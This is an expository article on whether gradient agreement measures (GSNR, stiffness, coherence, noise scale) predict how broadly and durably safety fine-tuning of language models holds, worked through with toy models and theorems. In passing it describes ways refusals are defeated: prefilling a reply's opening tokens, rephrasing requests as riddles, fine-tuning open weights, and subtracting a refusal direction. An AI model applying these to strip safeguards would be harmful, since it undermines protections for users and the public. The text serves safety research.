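# Gradient signal-to-noise measures and the shallowness of safety fine-tuning

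## What safety fine-tuning does and four meanings of shallow

Safety fine-tuning teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests and to be honest. It comes late in training, after the model has learned language and most of what it knows. A little further training, sometimes on harmless text, can often undo it, so that the model answers requests it used to refuse. One of several proposed explanations concerns gradients, the adjustments to the model computed from training examples. According to this explanation, if the adjustments from different safety examples conflict, the model memorizes cases instead of learning a general rule. Gradient signal-to-noise measures quantify this conflict by comparing the average adjustment with how much the adjustments vary.

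### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) divides training into pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token in a vast collection of text, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the prediction errors. The resulting base model does little besides continue text. Given a question about how to break into a house, it may continue with a method, another question, or the opening of a crime novel, because its training text included all of these kinds of writing.

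Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts paired with good replies and train the model to reproduce the replies. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the usual recipe for teaching refusal, which mixes ordinary prompts and answers with harmful prompts answered by refusals, and uses one training objective for the whole mixture. This procedure doesn't treat safety separately, so the model learns to imitate refusals in the same way as any other reply.

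Preference training uses comparisons between replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several replies to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. The language model then generates replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. If people rank "I can't help with that" above a list of burglary techniques, the refusal becomes more probable. Direct preference optimization drops the reward model and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, while keeping the model close to a fixed reference copy. A model can also supply some of the judgments. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) describes constitutional AI, where a model criticizes or compares replies using principles that humans have written.

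Companies usually run this sequence more than once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in production they keep revising the preference data, safety policies and reward models, so a refusal learned in one round has to last through the next.

Developers now also train models to do more than apologize and refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) replaces a reward for refusing correctly with the product *r* = *h* × *s*, where *h* scores helpfulness and *s* scores safety, each from 0 to 1. Working bomb instructions have *s* = 0, so their reward is 0 however helpful they are. A curt refusal is safe but scores low on *h*, so a refusal that gives its reasons and offers a safe alternative gets a higher reward. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that trains the model to reason before it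 answers, which helps it follow the company's policies. Before using example conversations and reinforcement learning, Anthropic trains the base model on synthetic documents about the principles its assistant, Claude, should follow, and on stories about AIs that behave well (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). "Safety fine-tuning" therefore covers several procedures, and a finding about supervised training on short apologies may not apply to the others.

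Developers teach honesty, including admitting ignorance, with the same tools. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, a penalty of λ for a wrong one, and 0 for "I don't know". If a model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected reward for answering is *p* − λ(1 − *p*), which exceeds 0 only when *p* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 1/2 when λ = 1 and 3/4 when λ = 3. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) treats "I don't know" and "I won't" as separate behaviours and trains them one after the other. Unlike the harmfulness of a request, the honesty of "I don't know" depends on the model. This difference matters for generalization because the right reply for one model can be wrong for another.

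### Loss, gradients and two measures of behaviour

Loss measures how badly the model predicted the target text. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token. If the target reply starts with "I" and the model assigns "I" a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. The loss on a whole reply *y* to a prompt *x* is the sum over its tokens, −Σ log π(*yₜ* | *x*, *y₍<ₜ₎*), where π is the model's probability for token *t* given everything before it.

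The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, each measuring how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Training multiplies the gradient by a small step size and subtracts the result from the parameters. With a gradient of (2, −1) and a step size of 0.1, the first parameter goes down by 0.2 and the second goes up by 0.1. A per-example gradient is the gradient of the loss on one training example, and training on that example alone would move the parameters in the opposite direction. Training usually averages the gradients of a group of examples, called a batch, before each step.

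Gradient agreement, or coherence, is the degree to which the gradients of different examples point the same way. It determines how much of each gradient remains when a batch is averaged. For example, the average of (3, 1) and (3, −1) is (3, 0), which keeps the part the two gradients share and cancels the part on which they differ. Gradients can also disagree without opposing each other. Gradients of (3, 0) and (0, 3) don't conflict, but neither example benefits from the other's adjustment.

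KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose a trained model opens its reply to a burglary question with "I" nine times in ten and "Sure" one time in ten, while its base model has the odds reversed. The divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. It would be 0 if the distributions were identical. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) computes the divergence at each position in a reply, which shows where safety training changed the model's predictions.

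Attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests with which a model complies. Qi and colleagues use 330 requests, so 33 harmful answers would give a rate of 10%. When there is no attack, they call this share the harmfulness rate and calculate it the same way. Ulurmak and Kurban stress that the figure depends heavily on the protocol, including who judges the answers and how many tries the attacker gets. If each try had an independent 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in a hundred tries would be about 63%.

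### Four things called shallow

Writers call safety training shallow in at least four senses, and a model's training can be shallow in one sense but not the others.

The best-known use of "shallow" concerns token depth, which is how far into a response safety training has changed the model's word probabilities. Qi and colleagues introduced the phrase "shallow safety alignment" for training that mainly changes the first few tokens, and they argue that current refusal training works this way. In their extreme case, training pushes the probability of a harmful reply's first token to 0 but leaves the probability of the remainder, given that first token, at 1. The whole reply then has probability 0 × 1 = 0, so the model looks safe, but it will complete the reply if somebody supplies the first token.

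Durability is how well a trained behaviour survives later training on other data. That training may be an attack, in which a few harmful examples can be enough to suppress refusals, or benign fine-tuning on data with nothing harmful in it. *TamperBench* (2026) points out that evaluators often test only the original model, which doesn't measure durability. The problem is most serious for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) observes that the attacker decides how long to keep training such a model.

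Breadth is how well a trained behaviour carries over to requests unlike those in training. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) calls the typical failure "mismatched generalization". Pretraining covers a far wider range of text than safety training does, so a model may understand requests in forms that its refusals don't cover. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) treats this failure as the main thing to explain about refusal training.

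Concentration is how few parameters, components or internal directions a behaviour depends on. A component might be an attention head, which carries information between positions in the text. A direction is a pattern of internal activity that engineers can add or subtract. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) treat concentration as an extension of token depth to the inside of the network, and consider it a fault when refusal depends on a few fragile components.

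Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for help with burglary, fraud and poisoning. We will consider versions of this model that each have one fault.

If a model's safety fine-tuning is shallow only in token depth, the model refuses harmful requests in any wording or language. It still refuses after a year of updates, and its refusals don't depend on any single component. But if a user can write the start of the model's reply and enters "Sure, here is how", the model completes the instructions.

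If poor durability is the only fault, getting the model to start a harmful answer doesn't work, because it stops mid-sentence and refuses. It also refuses in every language, and refusal has no single point of failure inside the network. But an afternoon of further training on harmless data, such as a restaurant chain's recipes, removes the refusals.

Suppose the recipes do no damage but the safety fine-tuning lacks breadth. The model then refuses every plainly worded harmful request, but it fully answers the same request when it is phrased as a riddle.

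The last version also refuses the riddle and has none of the earlier faults. But its refusals depend on one internal direction, and an engineer with access to the network can subtract it to get a model that refuses nothing. Ordinary training may never disturb that direction, so concentration differs from low durability.

These are logical possibilities. In real models the four may well occur together, and one may cause another, but a definition that merges them assumes a connection that experiments should test. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) does this when it introduces shallow alignment as alignment that depends on the first few output tokens and immediately calls it vulnerable to disruption.

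"Superficial" is ambiguous in a similar way. The "superficial alignment hypothesis" holds that post-training mostly brings out what pretraining has already taught. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) identifies three arguments under that name: that adapting a model takes few examples, that it takes changes to few parameters, and that a good prompt can do it with no change to the model at all. The paper unifies them with a single measure, the length of the shortest program that gets a given model to a given performance. This measures how little it takes to install a behaviour, which is a separate question from how little it takes to remove one.

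### The gradient hypothesis and its two claims

The gradient explanation of fragile refusals is that the per-example gradients in safety fine-tuning point in different directions, so the model memorizes the examples case by case. This memorization would make its refusals narrow and easy for later training to undo.

The first half of the chain adapts a general idea about neural networks. Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed that similar examples have similar gradients, which reinforce one another in the average, so training favours changes that help many examples at once. When examples have nothing in common, training fits them one by one.

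*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) illustrates this with a model small enough to work out by hand. It has six weights, four training examples and a fifth held back as a test. In the "real" dataset, each example has one feature of its own and one that all five share. Averaging the four gradients keeps the shared feature's component at full strength and cuts each private feature's component to a quarter. Training ends with a weight of 0.8 on the shared feature and 0.2 on each of the four private ones, and the model predicts −0.8 for the held-back example, whose correct value is −1. In the "random" dataset, the shared feature is blank. Training puts a weight of 1 on each private feature, so the model memorizes each of the four examples separately, fitting them perfectly but predicting 0 for the fifth.

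The last step in the chain combines two claims that need separate evidence. The breadth claim is that gradient agreement during safety training predicts how well refusals carry over to unfamiliar requests, and the durability claim is that it predicts how well they survive later training. Kutasov and colleagues separate the corresponding questions in their own work, asking whether good behaviour extends to situations far from the training data and whether it persists through reinforcement learning.

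The theory gives the breadth claim some support, but less than it may seem to. Chatterjee and Zielinski argue that when gradients agree, swapping one training example for another barely changes the finished model, and that a model this stable does well on new examples from the same distribution as its training data. If that data is a list of blunt requests, a burglary question recast as a riddle comes from a different distribution, so the argument doesn't cover it.

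The theory doesn't directly support the durability claim, because swapping a training example is different from training on new data afterwards. The toy model even suggests a reason to doubt the claim. Suppose the finished "real" model is trained further on one contrary example, the held-back input with its value flipped to +1. The shared weight drops from 0.8 to −0.1, and the predictions for all four original examples shrink from 1 to 0.1 in size. The same training leaves the "random" model's four memorized answers unchanged, because the contrary example has no feature in common with them. In this case, agreement made the lesson broader but less durable. A model with six weights is a poor guide to a language model, and benign fine-tuning does not directly oppose the lesson as the flipped example does, but the durability claim still needs its own argument.

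*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the gradient argument. It distinguishes how safe a model is right after safety training from how much of that safety survives further fine-tuning. The paper proposes that formulaic refusals are easy to learn and easy to overwrite because they are far from the model's ordinary language and depend little on what the prompt says. But it attributes the fragility to replies that hardly vary between prompts, which is a reason to expect their gradients to agree. Its account could therefore be right about why refusals are fragile even if the first step of the gradient argument is wrong.

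A good test of the breadth claim would compare models that refuse their own training requests equally well but differ in gradient agreement. If the claim is right, the models with more agreement should refuse more unfamiliar requests, and deliberately raising agreement while keeping the amount of data fixed should make a model refuse a wider range of requests. It would count against the claim if agreement made no difference, or if gradients agreed strongly on something trivial, such as apologizing whenever the word "bomb" appears. To test the memorization step, one can leave one request out of training and check whether the finished model still refuses it.

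Testing the durability claim requires models that start with the same attack success rate and the same breadth, then go through identical later training. The claim is supported if models with higher agreement in safety training keep more of their refusals. It is weakened if refusals with high agreement disappear just as fast, or if their survival depends only on the later training, such as its step size or how closely its data resemble harmful requests. Even a large drop in attack success rate measured right after safety training doesn't test this claim.

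## How gradient agreement is measured and what the theory proves

Testing either claim requires a measure of how much gradients agree. Researchers have proposed several, and most of them combine the same two quantities. The mean gradient, *G*, is the average of the per-example gradients over everything the data source could produce. The total variance, *V*, is the variance of the per-example gradients around *G*, summed over all the parameters.

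### The measures

*Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) defines the gradient signal-to-noise ratio (GSNR) of a single parameter as the squared mean of its per-example gradients divided by their variance. Suppose two examples give a parameter gradients of 4 and 2. Gradient descent on either example would lower the parameter. The mean is 3 and the variance is 1, so the GSNR is 9. If the gradients were 4 and −2 instead, the two examples would move the parameter in opposite directions. The mean would be 1 and the variance 9, so the GSNR would be only 1/9.

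Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, measure how a small training step on one example changes the loss on another. For a step of size ε, the loss changes by about −ε(*g*₁ · *g*₂), where *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the gradients of the loss on the two examples. The dot product *g*₁ · *g*₂ multiplies the gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. When it is positive, a small step on either example also lowers the loss on the other. Sign stiffness is the average sign of the dot product over many pairs, so it runs from −1 to 1. Cosine stiffness is the average dot product after each gradient is divided by its length, so only direction counts. Fort and colleagues calculate both for pairs of training examples and for pairs of one training example and one held-out example. The mixed pairs bear most directly on generalization because they measure how far progress on the training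 data carries over to data the model hasn't seen.

The coherence score, α, is Chatterjee and Zielinski's measure for a whole network:

α = |*G*|² / (mean of |*g*|²)

Here |*g*|² is the squared length of a per-example gradient. The numerator is proportional to the fall in average loss when all the examples share one small step. The denominator is proportional to the fall if each example took its own step. The score is 1 when all the gradients are identical and 0 when they cancel completely. Computing it requires only two running totals, whereas comparing every pair of examples takes time that grows with the square of the number of examples.

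α can be low even when examples don't conflict. Chatterjee and Zielinski prove that if the gradients of some examples have fallen to zero, the score shrinks in proportion to the share of examples that are left. Suppose a model already refuses nine in ten of its training requests so confidently that their gradients have practically vanished, and the remaining tenth have a score of 0.5 among themselves. The score for the whole set is then 0.05. Someone comparing the gradient agreement of two safety-trained models should therefore measure it at similar training losses.

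A network's score is an average of its layers' scores, weighted toward layers with larger gradients. The average can hide large differences between layers, and rescaling the layers can change the score even when the network still computes the same function.

The gradient noise scale, *B*, is the total variance divided by the squared length of the mean gradient:

*B* = *V* / |*G*|²

In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) use *B* to estimate the largest useful batch size. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) point out in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* that this use rests on strong assumptions about the optimizer and the shape of the loss. McCandlish and colleagues also warn that their argument is only about lowering the training loss and has no implications for generalization, so any connection between *B* and generalization needs separate support.

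The coherence score and the noise scale contain the same information. For any varying quantity, the mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so the mean of |*g*|² is |*G*|² + *V*. Substituting this into the definition of α and dividing through by |*G*|² gives

α = 1 / (1 + *B*)

A noise scale *B* of 1 corresponds to a score of 1/2, and a noise scale of 99 to a score of 0.01. GSNR is more detailed because it has a separate value for each parameter. If no parameter has a mean gradient of exactly zero, *B* is the average of 1/GSNR across parameters, weighted by each parameter's share of |*G*|².

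### From agreement to generalization in one step

Liu and colleagues connect these measures to generalization by analyzing a single training step. Their one-step generalization ratio, *R*, is the expected fall in test loss divided by the expected fall in training loss. When *R* is 1, both losses are expected to fall by the same amount, and when it is 0, only the training loss is expected to fall.

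The derivation starts with *n* training examples and *n* test examples, all drawn independently from the same source. The average gradient is *G* + *e* on the training set and *G* + *e*′ on the test set, where *e* and *e*′ are deviations due to which examples happened to be drawn. Both deviations average to zero over many draws. Averaging *n* independent gradients divides the variance by *n*, so the expected squared length of *e* is *V*/*n*.

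Now take one step of size λ along the training gradient. If λ is tiny, each loss falls by λ times the dot product of the training gradient with that loss's own gradient. The training loss therefore falls by

λ (*G* + *e*) · (*G* + *e*), which averages λ(|*G*|² + *V*/*n*).

The test loss falls by

λ (*G* + *e*) · (*G* + *e*′), which averages λ|*G*|².

The difference is the term *V*/*n*. The training loss gets an extra reduction because the step follows the accidents of the training set, and the test set has different accidents, so it gets no such benefit. Dividing the second average by the first gives

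*R* = |*G*|² / (|*G*|² + *V*/*n*) = 1 / (1 + *B*/*n*)

Liu and colleagues write the result in terms of GSNR:

*R* = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ *W*ⱼ / (*r*ⱼ + 1/*n*)

In this version, *r*ⱼ is the GSNR of parameter *j*, and *W*ⱼ is the share of the expected fall in training loss that comes from changing that parameter. A parameter with a low GSNR hurts generalization most when it also accounts for a large share of that fall.

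In this formula, *R* depends on how the noise scale *B* compares with the number of training examples, so the amount of data matters as much as agreement. If *B* is 1,000, which means a coherence score of about 0.001, *R* is 0.09 for 100 examples, 0.5 for 1,000 and 0.99 for 100,000. So a low coherence score on safety data doesn't by itself imply memorization.

The derivation assumes that the learning rate is small enough for the loss to change linearly over the step, so curvature has no effect, and that the training and test gradients share one distribution. The second assumption holds before training begins, because the starting parameters don't depend on which examples are in the training set. After the first step they do, so the assumption becomes an approximation that gets worse as the model fits its data. Liu and colleagues chose not to model this dependence. In safety fine-tuning, the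 assumption is reasonable at the start, when the model has not yet seen the safety examples, but increasingly doubtful once training repeats them.

To see how much this matters, Liu and colleagues trained small image classifiers on handwritten digits. They varied the network's width, used training sets of 1,000 to 15,000 images, and gave up to half of the images random labels. For each setting they trained on ten separate samples to measure *R* directly, then compared it with the formula's prediction. The two agreed closely early in training. Later the values scattered, but the correlation stayed high even after 2,500 passes through the data. On small colour photographs the match was looser from the beginning. They attributed this to the formula leaving out batch normalization, a technique that adjusts a network's internal activity using statistics from the current batch.

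*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) avoids the need for a separate test set by treating each example in a batch as a test case for a step taken on the others. Litman and Guo prove that, for a small step, the average improvement on the left-out example is the learning rate times the average dot product between different examples' gradients. This excludes each example's dot product with itself, which always helps lower the training loss. For a fresh batch, the average improvement is an unbiased estimate of how much the step lowers the loss on new data from the same source. On repeated passes through the data, the batch is no longer fresh, because the model has already trained on the examples used as tests.

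### A worked example

Chatterjee and Zielinski's toy model, with its six weights, four training examples and one held-out example, is small enough to check all of this by hand. Training starts with every weight at zero. In the "real" dataset, apart from a common factor, the training gradients are

(1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1).

The last entry belongs to the feature that all the examples share. Each gradient has a squared length of 2. Their average is (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 0, 1), whose squared length is 4 × 1/16 + 1 = 5/4. The coherence score is therefore (5/4)/2 = 5/8.

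In the "random" dataset, the last entry of every gradient is zero. Each gradient has squared length 1, and their average has squared length 4 × 1/16 = 1/4, so the score is 1/4.

The random dataset scores above zero, even though its examples have nothing in common, because a score calculated on a sample pairs each gradient with itself as well as with the others. Four of the 16 ordered pairs among four examples are self-pairs, and these produce the random dataset's whole score. For *m* unrelated gradients of equal length, the score is always 1/*m*. Chatterjee and Zielinski therefore often multiply the score by *m* and interpret the result as the number of examples, including itself, that each example helps at a given step. This number is 2.5 for the real dataset and 1 for the random one.

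Estimating |*G*|² using only pairs of different examples removes the bias. In the real dataset, any two different gradients overlap only in the last entry, so their dot product is 1 and the estimate of |*G*|² is also 1. Subtracting this from the average squared length of 2 leaves a variance of 1, so *B* = 1. With four training examples, *R* = 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8. In the random dataset, the dot product of any two different gradients is 0, so the estimate of |*G*|² is 0, *B* is infinite and *R* = 0.

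An estimator from McCandlish and colleagues gives the same answers without comparing pairs. It relies on averaging, which shrinks the noise in a gradient without changing the signal. For the real dataset, the squared gradient length is 2 for single examples and 5/4 for the average of four, so the estimate is (4 × 5/4 − 1 × 2)/(4 − 1) = 1. For the random dataset, it is (4 × 1/4 − 1 × 1)/3 = 0.

The held-out example confirms both values of *R*. In the real dataset, its gradient is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1), and its dot product with the average training gradient is 1. A small first step therefore lowers the held-out loss by λ and the training loss by 5λ/4, a ratio of exactly 0.8. In the random dataset, the held-out gradient is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0), which has no overlap with the training gradients, so the same step lowers the training loss by λ/4 but leaves the held-out loss unchanged.

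| Measure at the first step | "Real" dataset | "Random" dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence score, self-pairs included | 5/8 | 1/4 |
| Coherence score, different examples only | 1/2 | 0 |
| Cosine stiffness | 1/2 | 0 |
| Sign stiffness | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient noise scale | 1 | infinite |
| Predicted *R* for four training examples | 0.8 | 0 |
| Actual ratio for the held-out example | 0.8 | 0 |

The match doesn't last through training. Over the full run on the real dataset, the training loss falls from 0.5 to 0 and the held-out loss from 0.5 to 0.02, so the ratio of the held-out decrease to the training decrease is 0.96. The formula still predicts 0.8 at each step, because the training gradients shrink together and keep their directions. But the model's error on the held-out example shrinks more slowly than its errors on the training examples, so the held-out gradient becomes relatively large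 and each later step helps that example more than the formula predicts. Training and test gradients no longer share a distribution, which violates Liu and colleagues' second assumption. The formula's prediction is too low in this case, but it isn't guaranteed to be too low in general.

Litman and Guo use their result to derive a training rule that updates a parameter only if its squared mean gradient exceeds the gradient's variance divided by *b* − 1, where *b* is the batch size. In the toy example with *b* = 4, the shared weight passes because its gradient is the same for all four examples and so has no variance. Each private weight's gradient has a squared mean of 1/16 and a variance of 3/16. The threshold is 3/16 divided by 3, or 1/16, which the squared mean equals but does not exceed, so the private weights are not updated. The model then learns a weight of 1 on the shared feature and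 predicts the held-out value perfectly. In the random dataset no weight passes, so the model learns nothing. Chatterjee and Zielinski get the same outcome by replacing the average gradient with the median.

There is some evidence that this helps with preference training. Litman and Guo fine-tuned a small language model by direct preference optimization after reversing 30% of the preference pairs. Their method raised its accuracy on correctly labelled comparisons from 0.566 to 0.641. Measured by implied rewards, the model also stayed about three times closer to its reference copy. A reversed label produces a gradient that conflicts with the rest, which is the kind of noise the rule should remove. They didn't test the model on unfamiliar kinds of requests or after further training.

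### The stability theorem

Chatterjee and Zielinski's theorem covers a full training run rather than a single step. It makes precise their argument that gradient agreement leads to stability, and stability to generalization. Training is stable, in their sense, if replacing one training example with another from the same source barely changes the trained model's loss on the example that was replaced. The generalization gap is the expected difference between the loss on new examples and the loss on the training set.

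For a run of *T* steps on *m* examples, the theorem bounds the gap as follows:

|gap| ≤ (*L*²/*m*) Σₜ *A*ₜ ηₜ √(2(1 − αₜ))

The sum runs over the training steps, where ηₜ is the step size and αₜ is the coherence score just before the step. *L* is an upper limit on the length of any gradient. *A*ₜ is the product of (1 + η*β*) over all later steps, where *β* limits how quickly a gradient can change as the parameters move. If the gradients agreed perfectly at every step, both the square root and the gap would be zero.

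The proof compares two training runs that start from the same parameters and whose data differ in one example. The runs stay identical until they use that example, then move apart by an amount that depends on the difference between the two examples' gradients. The expected difference between two randomly drawn gradients is at most √(2(1 − α)) times their typical length, so strong agreement keeps the runs close. Later steps can magnify the distance, so the bound includes *A*ₜ and gives more weight to agreement early in training than late. *L* converts the distance between parameters into a difference in loss. The average difference in loss caused by changing one example equals the expected generalization gap, a standard result from earlier work on stability.

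Chatterjee and Zielinski call their bound "extremely loose" and recommend it only for qualitative conclusions. The bound is loose partly because of the magnification factor. If each step could increase the distance between the runs by 1%, a difference introduced at the start of a 1,000-step run could grow to about 20,000 times its original size.

The bound also responds too weakly to agreement. In a large image-recognition network, Chatterjee and Zielinski found that each of 50,000 examples helped about 40 examples when agreement was at its peak. Unrelated gradients would help only one, but 40 still corresponds to an α of only 0.0008. This makes the square root in the bound just 0.04% smaller than it would be with no agreement, so the bound barely distinguishes learning from memorizing. Even in the toy example, where agreement is high, the square root is only 1.4 times larger for the random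 dataset than for the real one, while the actual gap at the end of training is 25 times larger (0.5 against 0.02). Chatterjee and Zielinski suspect that scores for individual layers would give a tighter bound, but they haven't proved one.

Another problem with the proof is that the inequality about the difference between two gradients requires both examples to be fresh draws, independent of the current parameters. The replaced example meets this condition only until the model first trains on it. Afterwards the parameters have partly adapted to that example, so its gradient may be much smaller than a fresh example's, and the inequality need not hold. The argument is therefore better supported for a single pass through the data than for the repeated passes in which networks usually memorize. Litman and Guo face the same difficulty, but they explicitly assume independence from earlier training.

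Even if the theorem held without qualification, its converse would not follow. A small generalization gap implies stability as defined here, but neither implies gradient agreement. Enough data can make the gap small even when agreement is low, as the formula for *R* also implies when *n* is much larger than *B*. Short training has the same effect, and a model that takes no training steps has an expected gap of zero. A developer who finds that refusals generalize well therefore can't conclude that the gradients agreed.

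A model can also have a small gap and still behave badly. The toy model that learns nothing from the random dataset has no gap because it does equally badly on the training and held-out examples. The theorem covers average loss, not the attack success rate, which counts harmful answers. A refusal model could have nearly the same loss on training requests and on new ones from the same source and still answer too many harmful requests in both sets.

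### Test data from another source

These theorems all assume that the test examples come from the same source as the training examples, but the breadth claim is about requests that don't. Suppose the toy model keeps its four real training examples but is tested on an example that lacks the shared feature. The training gradients still have a coherence score of 5/8, and the formula still predicts an *R* of 0.8, but the actual ratio is 0 because the first step changes nothing the test example depends on. The same could happen with a harmful request rewritten as a riddle, if the feature the training requests share is blunt wording.

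The result is worse if the shared feature appears in the test example with the opposite sign, so that it points to the wrong answer. The first step then raises the test loss, and the ratio is −0.8. The finished model predicts 0.8 when the correct value is −1, which is further off than the 0 that the model that memorized the random dataset would predict. No measure calculated from the training gradients alone could distinguish these cases, because the training gradients are the same in all of them.

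In research on generalization across data sources, Cho, Kim and Kim (2025) warn in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* that the dominant gradient direction often comes from spurious features, which predict the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. They describe an earlier method by Michalkiewicz and colleagues that holds back the parameters with the *highest* GSNR, on the grounds that the model may be relying on them too heavily. This is nearly the reverse of Litman and Guo's rule, which updates only parameters with enough signal. The two rules suit different problems, because gradient agreement is evidence of a real pattern when new data will resemble the training data, but may be evidence of a shortcut when it won't.

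Cho and colleagues designed an optimizer that evens out how much each parameter contributes to *R*, and it outperformed established optimizers on five standard datasets for testing models on unfamiliar kinds of data. This is useful experimental evidence, but it doesn't extend the theory, because their formula for *R* still assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, and they only conjecture that evenly spread contributions improve generalization. *On the Difficulty of Learning a Meta-network for Training Data Selection* (2026) lists domain generalization among several areas where GSNR has served as a heuristic, and calls research on GSNR "relatively underexplored".

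### Later training on another objective

The durability claim is even further from what the theorems cover, because fine-tuning a finished model on new data changes where all the examples come from and often which behaviour training rewards.

Suppose a finished safety-trained model takes one small gradient step of size λ on new data. Let *s* be the average gradient of the refusal loss and *h* the average gradient of the loss on the new data, both measured before the step. The step changes the refusal loss by about −λ(*h* · *s*). If *h* and *s* point in opposite directions, refusals get worse, and if they are perpendicular, the step has no immediate effect on refusals. The coherence score of the safety data describes how refusal gradients relate to each other, so it contains no information about *h*.

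If safety training has reached a minimum of the refusal loss, *s* is zero and so is this first-order change. The damage then depends on how sharply the refusal loss curves upward in the direction of the new training, which α doesn't measure either.

Whether the trained toy model keeps what it learned therefore depends on what it is trained on next, even when gradient agreement during the original training is identical. Training it on the contrary example, the held-out input with its answer reversed, erases most of what it learned. Training it instead on an example that contains only the fifth private feature, which none of the four original examples has, leaves its original predictions unchanged.

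Agreement could still matter on average. It affects which features a model relies on, and later training may disturb some features more than others. Experiments are needed to tell whether that makes a language model's refusals more or less durable, and the answer will depend on the later data as much as on the safety data.

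## Does gradient agreement predict generalization in ordinary networks?

Most experiments on gradient agreement come from image recognition. The early ones, from 2019 to 2022, often compare real data with random data that contain nothing to learn. A large network can fit both almost perfectly, so its final training loss doesn't show whether it has found a general pattern. If agreement tracks generalization, it should be high on the real data and low on the random data.

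### Real data and random data

Liu and colleagues made this comparison on small colour photographs. They trained one network on the correct labels and another on randomly assigned ones, and both training losses fell to zero. The average GSNR rose early in training and stayed high with correct labels, but stayed low throughout with random ones. They also measured the share of examples whose gradients for a given parameter had the same sign. With correct labels, this share rose from about 50%, the level expected by chance, to only about 56%. Gradient agreement can therefore be useful even when the gradients are almost evenly split between the two signs.

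To find out why GSNR rises, Liu and colleagues trained a tiny two-layer network on 200 examples to multiply two numbers. When both layers could learn, the second layer's average GSNR rose sharply. When they froze the first layer at its random starting values, the second layer's GSNR fell and stayed low. The rise depended on the first layer learning useful features. For example, the output of one first-layer unit had a correlation of −0.11 with the correct answer at the start and 0.47 when GSNR peaked. Agreement thus comes partly from training, so measuring it beforehand may miss it.

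Chatterjee and Zielinski ran a larger comparison in 2022. They trained one ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained another on a version of ImageNet with every image replaced by random noise. They used no explicit techniques against overfitting, and both networks reached nearly perfect training accuracy.

At intervals during training, Chatterjee and Zielinski took 50,000 examples and estimated how many of them each example helped, counting itself. On photographs, this number started near 1, peaked at about 40 within the first few passes through the data, stayed around 20 while the loss was falling, and ended near 1 again. On noise, it usually stayed below 5. ResNet-50 uses batch normalization, which makes an example's gradient depend on the rest of its batch, so they estimated the number indirectly from the gradients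 of whole batches.

Because noise is an extreme comparison, Chatterjee and Zielinski also compared two sets of real photographs: images that ResNet-50 reliably learned early in training and images it reliably learned late. Each set had 500,000 images for training and 50,000 for testing. The early-learned images had higher gradient agreement and a smaller generalization gap. They seem to have been easier to learn because they were similar to one another, rather than because each was simpler to fit on its own. When Chatterjee and Zielinski trained the network on one image at a time, they found no statistically significant difference between the two sets in how many steps it needed.

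This experiment supports the theory better than the comparison with noise does, because both datasets contained something to learn. It still doesn't isolate the effect of agreement. For instance, if the late-learned set contained more ambiguous or mislabelled photographs, those would lower both agreement and test accuracy.

### When memorization produces agreement

The results were less clear for AlexNet, an older image-recognition network. When Chatterjee and Zielinski trained it on pure noise, agreement rose until each example helped about 40 examples, the same peak ResNet-50 had reached on real photographs. A peak of 40 alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a network is learning or memorizing. However, AlexNet's own peak on photographs was more than twice as high and came much earlier in training.

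The difference reappeared when each layer was measured separately. In AlexNet's first layer, the gradients from different noise images had almost nothing in common, so training on one image did little to reduce the loss on the others. Agreement in that layer was much higher on photographs. In the last few layers, agreement was similar on noise and photographs, and these layers raised the average for the whole network. Chatterjee and Zielinski call the whole-network score a "blunt instrument" for this reason.

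They had met a similar surprise before AlexNet. In *Making Coherence Out of Nothing At All* (2020), they found that memorization itself creates agreement. The toy model with four unrelated examples can show how this happens if we add a second layer, a single positive weight that multiplies the first layer's output. In the first layer, each example adjusts only its own private weight. As these weights grow, the output gets the right sign for all four examples but is still too small, so increasing the second-layer weight improves the fit to all four. The second layer then has perfect agreement, even though the first layer is memorizing. The held-out example doesn't benefit, because its private weight is still zero and its output therefore stays zero however large the second-layer weight becomes.

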